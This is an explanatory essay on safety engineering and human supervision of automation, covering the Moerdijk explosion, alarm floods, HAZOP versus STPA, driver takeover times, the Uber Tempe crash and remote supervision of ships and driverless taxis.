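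One part of the system may not have worked as intended. The trip had already closed the gas outlet once that evening, and the outlet had reopened. The second time, it stayed shut, and the Dutch Safety Board could not explain why. In her CAST analysis, Leveson is inconsistent about whether the computer or a person reopened it the first time, and she recommends examining the software closely. In her 2026 paper, however, she describes the lack of an automatic reset as a design decision. If a software fault kept the outlet shut, Moerdijk is a weaker example of an accident without failures than she suggests, although the relief valves would still have been too small.

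Reopening the outlet might not have been safe either, because liquid could have reached the flare. As at the English batch reactor, a rule meant to prevent one danger made another worse. An STPA analyst would have had to ask when closing the outlet is hazardous, and could easily have answered "while the reactor is producing gas". One solution would be for the same trip to cut off the heating. But STPA prompts analysts to question assumptions without identifying which are false, so the analyst could still have dismissed the problem if the plant's chemists were certain that ethylbenzene could not produce gas there.

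Leveson traces the causes up through management and government. Managers seemed to rely on operators to notice anything strange and stop the process, without giving them the training and information they needed. Government inspectors mostly checked that Shell had documented its procedures, with a few spot checks on whether staff followed them. Meijer (2019), in *Dutch Court Orders Shell to Pay $2.8 mln Fine*, reports that a court fined the company €2.5 million for not doing enough to prevent the explosion and for a later leak.

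Leveson worked from the published report, interviewed nobody and had to guess at parts of Shell's organisation. Her analysis was part of a European exercise in which teams applied several methods to the same accidents. JRC (2018), a summary from the European Commission's research centre, warns that applying one of the other methods to a finished report can leave doubts about timing and causes. Leveson's analysis has the same limitation. For example, nobody knows why the operators did not notice that the gas outlet was closed.

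### What an alarm response is worth

Process engineers estimate the value of such safeguards with layer of protection analysis. They start with how often a fault occurs and multiply by the chance that each protective layer fails:

frequency of losses = frequency of the fault × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × …

Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) explains that an operator's action can enter this calculation as the start of an accident, as an independent layer of protection against one, or as part of a formally specified safety function. The international standard for such functions, IEC 61511, requires engineers to include the operator's role when they design and check safety systems.

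Suppose that the heated tank develops a fault once in 10 years, that the operator fails to correct it one time in 10, and that there is no trip. The expected frequency of losses is

1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100 per year

or one loss in 100 years. A trip that fails once in 100 demands would lengthen this to one in 10,000 years. Analysts often use one in 10 for an operator who has a clear alarm, a simple response and plenty of time. The temperature alarm at Moerdijk gave the operator 23 seconds to understand and stop something that nobody thought possible. Its correct value in the calculation is no protection at all.

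As with the train's two position sensors, multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers are independent. In real plants, a fault often weakens the protection against it.

#### Alarm floods

On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disturbed several of its units. A valve had closed but the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up behind it for hours. In the 11 minutes before the resulting explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The explosion injured 26 people.

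If each alarm took 30 seconds to read, understand and act on, the operators had more than two hours of work to share between them. EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guide, recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The rate at Milford Haven was 25 times the recommended maximum for an upset.

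Now suppose that one in four of the tank's faults comes with a flood of other alarms, and that the operator misses the important one in eight out of 10 floods. The average chance of failure is then

1/4 × 8/10 + 3/4 × 1/10 = 27.5%

With one fault every 10 years, this means a loss about every 36 years instead of every 100. Nearly three quarters of the losses happen during alarm floods, so an assessor who watches the operator handle single alarms on a quiet day will learn little about the main danger.

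Engineers can reduce alarm floods by removing alarms that require no action and suppressing those that only follow from another alarm. But a low alarm rate is not enough. At Moerdijk, the number of alarms was not unusual for a restart and the operators could have handled them, but they had learned from experience that alarms during a restart did not matter. HSE asks that every alarm be useful and relevant, which is stricter than limiting the number of alarms. A plant might meet this requirement by setting separate alarm limits for start-up, so that an alarm during start-up means something is wrong with it.

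#### One sensor for control and alarm

Floods make an operator less likely to respond. A shared sensor can leave the operator with nothing to respond to.

Suppose that half of the tank's faults happen because its temperature sensor sticks at a low reading. The control system adds steam because the tank seems too cold. If the alarm uses the same sensor, it stays silent while the tank overheats. The operator can then help only with the other half of the faults:

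1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/10 = 55%

| Situation | Chance that the operator does not correct the fault | Average time between losses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sensor, no floods | 10% | 100 years |
| Flood with one fault in four | 27.5% | About 36 years |
| Shared sensor causes half the faults | 55% | About 18 years |

Better training barely improves the last case. Even a perfect operator would only extend the interval to 20 years, whereas a second sensor would restore it to nearly 100. If the trip also reads the shared sensor, a plant with a calculated rate of one loss in 10,000 years could have one about every 20 years.

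The figures for the tank are invented, but the method does have this weakness. An analyst using it can easily add a layer to a spreadsheet but will struggle to see what the layers have in common. Drawing the control structure lets the analyst check which sensors, power supplies and people appear in more than one loop before multiplying any figures.

### A trial of HAZOP against STPA

The process industry usually looks for such problems with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through the plant's drawings section by section and asks what would happen if there were no flow, more pressure, a lower temperature and so on. For each deviation it lists causes, consequences and actions. The method suits pipes and vessels well, but it is less suited to a trip that works correctly and traps gas, because that deviation begins with a correct command.

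The best comparison so far is a 2022 trial by Jamal and colleagues at a fertiliser plant, which Leveson describes in detail. The trial examined a system with automated and human controls that removes carbon dioxide from the plant's process gas. A HAZOP team had analysed the system before it went into service and produced 436 actions, many about interlocks, alarms and procedures. Independent reviewers then checked the results for gaps.

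A hydrogen fire later broke out, partly because the HAZOP had not identified a requirement. The valve supplying seal gas should have closed when the methanator (a reactor that converts leftover carbon oxides into methane) tripped.

A separate team then applied STPA to the same system. Its members did not know about the fire and could use only information from before the plant began operating. Experts on both teams had more than a decade of experience with their method. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, spent less than half the time and knew the plant less well. Both teams found ordinary problems such as blocked valves, but only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the fire and the corrections the plant later made.

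The HAZOP team had also given too little attention to missing logic in the automatic controls, conflicting commands and operators' mistaken assumptions about the automation. One example was an automatic trip that works in every situation except one. An operator who has seen it work many times will reasonably expect it to work again.

This is impressive for a smaller team, but it is one system in one plant. The choice of plant also put HAZOP at a disadvantage, because the researchers were testing STPA on a fire problem that HAZOP was already known to have missed. For a fair comparison, they would also need plants where an STPA came first and something still went wrong. Better still, two teams could analyse a set of new plants before start-up, and the researchers could wait to see which problems appeared.

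Leveson gives the number of actions only for HAZOP. A count of STPA's recommendations would also help, because a method that generates thousands of warnings will include the right one more often, but the plant's engineers then have to find it.

The researchers behind the trial may not be neutral. Their names are garbled in the reference list of Leveson's paper, but one appears to be John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with her. This doesn't make the result wrong, since the teams worked independently and without knowledge of the fire, but it would be valuable for outsiders to repeat the trial.

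Leveson thinks such comparisons are only beginning and wants more evidence on how trained analysts perform and what the methods cost. She accepts that the industry's answer may be something other than STAMP. In the meantime, a plant can use both methods, keeping HAZOP for its pipes and vessels and using STPA where automatic trips, operators and start-up procedures interact. If the fertiliser trial is a guide, this would add less than half to the effort of the HAZOP.

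### Remote control rooms and AI advice

Oil and gas companies are moving some operators away from the equipment they control. The explosion at Moerdijk illustrates the safety case for this, as it hit two people who were working opposite the unit. One difficulty is deciding who or what will do the jobs that still have to be done by hand at the plant. At Moerdijk, the explosions disabled the remote-controlled containment valves, and the alternative valves worked only by hand. Because of the fire, nobody could try to close them until about 02:30.

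Remote operation also makes several layers of protection depend on a data link. If the same link carries the alarm to the operator and the command back to the plant, a broken link removes both the warning and the response. The automatic trip therefore has to work on site without the link. Remote operators also miss information that designers did not list as feedback, such as an unusual noise or smell, or a remark from a colleague who has just walked past a pump.

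Companies may also want one control room to run several installations. *Safety by Design*, by Bjørneseth, Johnsen and colleagues, includes a chapter on this arrangement in the petroleum industry, based on conceptual designs. The extra installations may add little work on most days, but a storm or power cut can disturb them all at once, and the same few people then receive all the alarms. Even if the alarms from each installation stay within the guidelines, an operator watching four installations can receive more than they can handle.

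Saghafian, Sætren and colleagues (2025), in *Human Factors and Design Principles for Safe Remote Operations*, reviewed nine articles on automation and remote operation in the petroleum sector. They recommend bringing in the right expertise before design begins, following guidelines for human-centred design, and testing throughout. This is sound advice, and Moerdijk's unreviewed work instructions show the danger of neglecting it. But nine articles are a small sample, and the advice would suit almost any control room and does not specify how many installations one operator can safely watch.

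AI could help particularly with alarm floods by ranking the alarms, even if it sometimes ranks them badly. Suppose an AI system ranks the tank's alarms during a flood, and the operator then misses the important one in two floods out of 10 instead of eight. The time between losses rises from about 36 years to 80. If in one flood out of 10 the system ranks the important alarm so low that the operator never sees it, the time between losses is still about 69 years.

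The AI and the operator are not independent layers of protection, though. An operator who usually follows the AI's advice is a weak check on it, and if the AI and the alarm rely on the same stuck temperature sensor, both will be wrong. The AI is more useful if it compares the sensor reading with other evidence, such as the amount of steam going into the tank, and shows the operator any mismatch. The operator then has a reason to doubt the reading and something to check.

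Leveson expects AI to worsen the existing problems of supervising automation, because operators' work already depends on difficult reasoning that designers can't easily turn into procedures. She offers no evidence on AI specifically, but the Moerdijk accident gives one reason for concern. Restarts are harder for an AI to learn, because a unit that restarts after a catalyst change every three or four years produces very few examples. An AI adviser trained on the earlier restarts might have learned, as the operators had, that pressure swings are normal. To do better, it would have needed information that the catalyst had changed and that the test everyone relied on dated from 1977.

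## People as a backup for automation

Companies often apply the participation claim in a weak form, in which the automation does the work while a person watches and steps in if something goes wrong. This seems to add human judgement while keeping all the machine's advantages. The train attendant with the override key had this kind of job, and so did the pilots whom Boeing expected to correct MCAS. The arrangement works only if the person can notice a rare fault, understand it and act in time.

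### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge gave the classic account of why people have difficulty monitoring automation. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people can sustain attention for only about half an hour when very little happens on the display they are watching. Plants therefore use alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working, and an operator who has seen the automation run well for months is unlikely to be checking. Requiring a written log helps little, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

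Automation can also hide a fault as it develops. Suppose a tank has a slow leak and its controller opens the inlet valve a little further each hour to make up the loss. The level stays steady and the operator sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the level starts to fall. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to warn of unusual movements in the variables they adjust.

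An operator who takes over from automation has to rely on skills that have faded. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshoot and have to correct themselves. An experienced operator who has only monitored for years may perform like a beginner again. The process is also probably behaving strangely if it needs a person to take over. Operators who controlled plants by hand used to arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has just been called to the panel by an alarm has no time to do this.

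Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for an operator to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides faster and takes more into account. The operator cannot follow each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Her remedies depend on how fast a failure develops. If a shutdown is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Where there is more time, operators can keep their skills by running the process by hand for part of each shift or by practising on a simulator. The most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice at work.

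Bainbridge was writing about process plants and cockpits, and the half-hour limit on sustained attention comes from very dull laboratory tasks. Drivers have more to look at than the people doing those tasks, but much less time to react than plant operators or pilots.

### How long a takeover takes

A partly automated car steers and keeps its distance from other traffic, but the driver must watch the road throughout. A conditionally automated car lets the driver do something else and signals them to take over when it reaches its limits. The driver then has to look up, understand the situation, decide what to do, and steer or brake.

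Researchers timed the visible stages in a driving simulator with 60 people aged 20 to 76. The table gives the times by which 90% of them had completed each stage after a very distracting task. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 33 metres per second.

| Stage | Time after the alert | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road | 3–4 seconds | 100–133 metres |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds | 200–233 metres |
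| Automation switched off | 7–8 seconds | 233–267 metres |

A driver who then brakes hard needs roughly another 80 metres to stop.

Average takeover times are much shorter. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and defined takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one collection of 520 cases, the mean was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 91 metres, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Across another 1,143 takeovers, reported by four manufacturers, the mean was 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues warn that results from real cars and simulators can differ substantially. They also warn that a minority of drivers take far longer than average, so a warning time based on the average would give many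 people too little time.

The table omits understanding and deciding because researchers cannot observe them directly. They have to time an action instead, and their choice of action affects what they measure. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (Wan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study, stopped timing when the driver pressed a "takeover" button, which a driver can do before understanding why the car needs help. Reaction times did not differ significantly between drivers who had been watching videos and drivers who had been reading news and sending messages, although their eye movements did.

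A longer warning can slow drivers' reactions but make their takeovers safer. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. Another study it cites found that drivers were most aware of the situation with 16 to 30 seconds' warning. At 120 km/h, a car travels a kilometre in 30 seconds. It can give that much notice of a motorway exit, but not of a load that has just fallen off a lorry. Liang and colleagues add that drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. They suggest setting the warning time to the driver's predicted takeover time plus a margin, which requires the car to predict that time accurately.

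In Pipkorn, Tivesten and Flannagan's *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, every participant switched the automation off within 10 seconds of a take-over request. The order of their actions varied, and where they were looking when the alert came mattered more than how many requests they had experienced. Switching the automation off doesn't complete the takeover. *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* describes a stage without control, then a stage in which drivers overshoot, and then stable driving. Bainbridge's out-of-practice plant operators overshot in much the same way.

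*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real vehicles and found that when they reached the limits of their steering systems, they alerted the driver only about half a second before leaving the lane. Drivers take 2.72 seconds on average to take over, about five times as long, so the alert is useless to anyone who is not already watching the road.

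### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

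| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and the software holds back its braking |
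| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the car begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's classification, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could therefore predict such a crossing only if it tracked the person consistently as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

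Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay in braking because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the operator got no alert. The car travelled about 19 metres during the delay. By the end of it, a crash was unavoidable within the software's braking limit, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to soften an impact. The company had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to avoid possible interference between the radars.

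All this left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. The NTSB found that she had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, probably soon enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

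The design could have worked that night, but it depended on sustained monitoring, which people do badly. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely checked the in-car video of the operators. In effect, the operator left the braking to software that relied on the operator to do it.

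Uber later brought back the second operator and installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also changed the software to keep an object's tracking history, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake without the delay, even when braking could only lessen an impact. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on as well. The changes to the car are probably more dependable, since they work whether or not anyone is paying attention.

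### Why the nearest person takes the blame

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges against Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone, and that Uber should share the blame.

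Elish (2019) used the case in *Moral Crumple Zones* to illustrate a wider pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish noted how quickly press coverage turned to the operator after the release of the video from inside the car. The local police chief had suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault.

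The Tempe crash fits this description only partly. The operator had a clear view, working controls and enough time, which is more than the captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* had. If the NTSB is right about the television show, she neglected her main duty. But Uber had designed her job and could check how its operators were doing it, so it is consistent to hold both her and Uber responsible.

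Elish's argument is stronger on how regulators define a malfunction. An aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. The same could happen with cars. Suppose a car gives the specified five seconds' warning but its driver needs eight. An investigator who compares each part of the system with its specification will find fault only with the driver.

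Elish does not claim that operators always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. By the time the public heard about it, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer after months of inquiry. An operator is more likely to be blamed when an accident is public from the first day and the operator is the most visible part of the system. Blaming a worker can be unsafe as well as unfair. McDonnell Douglas blamed a baggage handler for the first DC-10 cargo door accident, and a door opened again less than two years later.

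### Partly automated cars in ordinary use

Uber had trained its operator and was paying her to watch, but most drivers of partly automated cars have neither training nor a supervisor. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation were part of the probable cause of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, later examined the problem on a larger scale. In its main investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which closed in April 2024, it reviewed 956 crashes and judged 467 relevant. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Tesla had by then recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks on drivers' attention, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating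 about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the company's more advanced system, which drivers must also supervise, had run red lights and entered the wrong lane.

These files show that the human backup often fails, but they are not enough to calculate a failure rate. A driver who takes over in time has no crash to report, and the counts do not include the distance driven.

Insurance data allow a fairer comparison. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, and its sister institute published studies of Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation. The institutes found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes, though the cars were several years old and newer systems may do better. Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, has a good record of preventing rear-end crashes. It reverses the roles, because the person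 drives and the machine watches for a rare event, which is the part of the job that people do worst and that sensors can do for hours.

### When a human check helps

The earlier condition for a person's presence to reduce losses also applies to individual decisions. Let *p* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the person corrects, and *f* the share of right decisions that the person wrongly overrules. If all errors do equal harm, the check helps only when

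*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

If a machine errs once in 100 decisions, a person who catches half of its errors reduces the total number of errors only if they wrongly overrule fewer than about one in 200 of its correct decisions. If the machine errs once in 10,000 decisions, the limit is about one in 20,000.

Dividing both sides by *p* × *f* gives another way to see the problem:

*c* / *f* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

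If a machine errs once in 10,000 decisions, its supervisor has to be about 10,000 times as likely to intervene when it is wrong as when it is right to do more good than harm. Being more cautious does not achieve this, because a cautious supervisor intervenes more often in both cases. A supervisor who never intervenes does no harm but is no use. The supervisor needs a way to tell the two cases apart, which usually means having information that the machine lacks.

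The near-grounding of the cruise ship *Viking Sky* shows how valuable such information can be. In March 2019 the ship was sailing off the Norwegian coast in a storm with 1,373 people on board. The oil in its diesel generators was low and sloshing about, and automatic protection shut the generators down to prevent damage. The ship lost all propulsion and came within about a ship's length of running aground. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, argues that the system should have let the crew postpone the shutdown, since sheltered water was only half an hour away. The crew knew about the storm and the rocks, which the protection system didn't take into account. However, postponing the shutdown might have wrecked the engines or started a fire, and human error may have been the reason the oil was low.

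#### Why the person may catch fewer errors as the machine improves

The calculation above kept *c* at one half for both machines, which is probably too generous to the person watching the better one. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. They watch these systems less closely and get less practice. The remaining errors may also be the hardest to recognise, because engineers have already removed the obvious ones.

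If *c* fell to one tenth for the machine that errs once in 10,000 decisions, the limit on wrongful overruling would drop to about one in 100,000. The supervisor would be less useful, but the better machine would still be preferable because the whole system would be much safer. Leaving aside wrongful overruling, the old machine and its supervisor would let through 50 errors in every 10,000 decisions, and the new pair fewer than one.

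Finding out whether a supervisor meets the condition is also hard. To show with 95% confidence that *f* is below one in 20,000, a company would have to observe about 60,000 correct decisions without a wrongful intervention. To estimate *c* from 100 real machine errors, it would have to observe about a million decisions. The company could insert artificial faults to get results sooner, but Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system that seems to fail often. Simulators avoid that problem, although people in a simulator know they are being tested.

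Unequal harms can change the answer. If missing an error is *H* times as bad as wrongly overruling a correct decision, the condition becomes

*H* × *p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

On a slow shuttle bus whose attendant has a stop button, a needless stop annoys the passengers, but a missed one could kill a pedestrian. If *H* is 100, *p* is one in 10,000 and *c* is one half, the attendant can stop the bus needlessly once in about 200 decisions and still do more good than harm. *H* is much smaller on a motorway, where sudden braking can itself kill someone. Uber's engineers faced the same trade-off when they delayed the car's braking, and they gave too little weight to the harm of missing a pedestrian.

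### What experiments with AI have found

The largest body of evidence on such combinations comes from experiments with AI advice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The average loss was 0.23 standard deviations, a fairly small effect.

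The average combines two opposite results. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54. This pattern is expected from the condition for a useful check, and it counts against the usual backup arrangement, in which a weaker decision-maker supervises a stronger one. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content such as text and images.

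These results apply only partly to a control room or a car. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then, so the unfavourable case is probably more common now. In most laboratory tasks the AI is wrong often enough for participants to learn to doubt it, and a session is too short for them to lose any skills. A bored supervisor of a very reliable machine may therefore do worse than the participants. An experienced operator may do better, because many participants had no expertise and no information beyond what the AI had.

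Later studies of professionals at work have had mixed results. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported a randomised trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 Swedish women. AI sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each low-risk scan, and two read each high-risk scan. This method found 29% more cancers than the standard double reading, with 44% less reading work and hardly any more false alarms. The radiologists examined every scan themselves, so their role was more active than a backup's. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.

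Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths during colonoscopy. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, and other changes at the centres may explain part of the decline. If the AI caused the decline, the doctors lost within months some of the skill they would need whenever the AI was unavailable or wrong.

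### Keeping the driver's hands on the task

Designers of shared control accept much of this criticism but draw a different conclusion. They would keep the driver steering all the time while a motor in the steering column adds force. The driver feels through the wheel which way the system is steering, and can give way or push back. Because the driver never stops steering, there is no sudden handover.

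Wada (2019), in *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development*, explains how engineers can measure who is in charge. They multiply the turning force that each applies to the wheel by the car's sideways speed, and average the result over a short period:

*w* = average of (turning force × sideways speed)

The value is positive when the car moves in the direction that the driver or the system is pushing.

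| Driver's *w* | System's *w* | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | The driver, with the system's help |
| Positive | Negative | The driver, against the system's resistance |
| Negative | Positive | The system |

When the system leads, engineers cannot easily tell from these figures whether the driver agrees with it. This is a problem because a driver who resists the system may have seen something it has not detected.

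Shared control might also protect the driver's skills. Wada proposes giving drivers enough help to make the task easier but not effortless. In experiments with reverse parking, drivers performed better with the assistance and still parked better than before once it was removed. This is an encouraging answer to Bainbridge, but parking is slow and drivers can practise it as often as they like, which they cannot do with emergencies.

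People can also become dependent on shared control. Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015), in *Should drivers be operating within an automation-free bandwidth?*, tested several kinds of steering guidance on 32 people in a simulator. All of them prevented drivers from straying more than 0.7 metres from the centre of the lane. Continuous guidance kept the car closest to the centre, but when the researchers switched it off without warning, the drivers briefly steered worse. This did not happen with guidance that acted only when the car had drifted half a metre. Designers therefore have to choose between better steering in normal operation and a driver who copes better when the system fails.

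The method suits tasks in which both partners can act continuously on the same control. It would have helped less in Tempe, where the main question was whether an object on the road was about to move into the car's path. The method also sacrifices much of what buyers want from automation, because a driver who has to keep steering can't read or sleep. According to Elish, Google's self-driving car project instead decided that it could not reasonably solve the handover problem and stopped designing cars that relied on a driver to take over in the hardest situations.

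## Supervising ships and driverless taxis from a distance

Google's self-driving car project became Waymo, whose taxis now carry passengers through American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Staff in offices help when the software cannot interpret a situation. Researchers have planned a similar arrangement for cargo ships. Remote supervision, the oversight of ships or vehicles by staff elsewhere, spares people from watching one reliable machine all day. But a supervisor called on to help has not followed the journey, depends on the sensor data transmitted, and may be busy with another vehicle.

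### How a request for help works

On an ordinary trip a driverless taxi steers, brakes and plans its own route. A request for help then goes roughly as follows:

1. The software meets a situation it cannot interpret with enough confidence, such as traffic cones that half block a lane.
2. The taxi slows down or stops and sends a request to a remote assistant, often as a specific question.
3. The assistant looks at images from the taxi's cameras and a map of the objects the software has detected.
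4. The assistant answers the question or suggests a path.
5. The software uses the answer in its own planning, and the taxi drives on. If no answer comes, it waits or looks for a safe place to stop.

Waymo describes remote assistance as a source of extra information in challenging or uncommon situations. A human assistant advises the software, which keeps control of the steering and brakes. In remote driving, a person works the controls while watching live video. If the video arrives half a second late, a car travelling at 50 km/h is already about seven metres past the position shown on screen. Advice is less sensitive to delay because the software handles everything that needs a fast reaction. But an assistant can give wrong advice about a situation the software correctly flagged as uncertain.

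Ships usually give remote operators more time to respond than driverless taxis do. The EU project MUNIN, which began in 2012, designed a 200-metre bulk carrier that would cross oceans with nobody on board and avoid collisions by itself. Operators in a control centre on shore would monitor it and could override it at any time.

An operator can safely stop watching such a ship only if the automation gives enough warning. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, turn this into a condition:

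*L* > *R*

*R* is the longest time the operator needs to understand the situation and take over. *L* is how far ahead the automation can reliably predict that it will not need the operator. Rødseth and Wennersberg expect *R* to be less than a minute in a control centre, based partly on experiments with car drivers, which may be a poor guide to ships. If a crew sleeps on board and nobody on shore is on call, *R* could be 20 minutes. In that time, a ship at 15 knots and an oncoming ship at the same speed each cover five nautical miles, so the radar has to detect danger at least ten nautical miles away. They think this may be feasible in fair weather on the open sea.

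The condition gives three ways of running the ship:

| Situation | Who is in control | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions the automation was not designed for | Operator | Be ready to act immediately |
| Conditions it was designed for, but it cannot tell how long they will last | Operator | Keep paying attention, with short breaks at most |
| Conditions it was designed for, and it can give enough warning | Automation | Respond to alerts, and otherwise do something else |

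An autopilot that can run unsupervised in empty water needs someone to watch it among other ships, unless a radar gives the operator enough warning to respond. Whether a ship counts as autonomous therefore depends on the machine, the operator's response time and the surrounding traffic together.

Rødseth and Wennersberg expect that ships will still need some people. Owners will want to change a ship's orders during a voyage, the law will require a captain somewhere, and few companies would leave such a valuable ship unsupervised. They also argue that once a company has operators on shore, it is cheaper to have them handle the most complex situations than to automate those too. This again follows the left-over principle, and it leaves the hardest cases to the person who knows least about the voyage.

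In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe considers what a remote operator needs in the first minute after an alarm. He cites as a warning the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the automation handed control to pilots who could not make sense of their instruments. Porathe proposes a display that opens automatically when a ship raises an alarm. It shows the situation, the software's interpretation of it, the action the software has chosen, the alternatives, and a countdown to when a decision is due. The software may already be carrying out its plan, which the operator can override, so the ship still has a controller if the operator is slow to respond.

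If the software fails to detect a problem, no alarm sounds, and if it misdiagnoses the problem, the display shows the wrong information. Porathe also suggests running a copy of the ship's software in the control centre, so that operators can see what the ship is probably doing during a short break in communication. The copy soon becomes unreliable because it no longer receives the ship's sensor data. Both ideas come from desk research that included no trials with operators.

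### What "harmony" meant on the bridge

In *Seeking Harmony in Shore-based Unmanned Ship Handling*, first presented in 2014, Man, Lundh and Porathe (2021) use "harmony" to mean a balance between what the sea demands and what the ship's handler can do. The handler uses the ship as a tool to keep that balance. For example, an officer who feels the ship being drawn towards the bank of a narrow channel slows down or adjusts the turn. Harmony in this sense is between the ship and its surroundings, and does not refer to a division of work between the person and a computer.

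Officers rely on what seafarers call ship sense, a feeling for the vessel that comes from its pitching and vibration, the pattern of the waves, and the sound of the wind and engine. An operator on shore loses this feedback, much as operators in remote control rooms lose the noises and smells of a plant.

To find out what else would change, Man and colleagues held a two-hour group interview with ten students training as ship's officers. The students listed what they would do on board and on shore, and compared the two. When discussing work on board, they talked most about feeling, and said that their bodies reacted faster than the instruments. On shore, they expected to receive more information but to be less able to tell what mattered. They also expected to be less stressed, perhaps to the point of complacency. Several worried about repairs, since much of a crew's work is maintenance. The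 students doubted that anyone could build a system reliable enough to depend on. Among the human factors, they gave priority to situation awareness, the ability to perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next.

Some students wanted a simulator on shore, with a joystick and a three-dimensional view. Others wanted motion sensors on the ship to report its rolling and vibration. Either would restore part of the feedback that operators lose by working on shore. But an officer on board feels a roll without looking, while numbers on a screen give a remote operator more to read.

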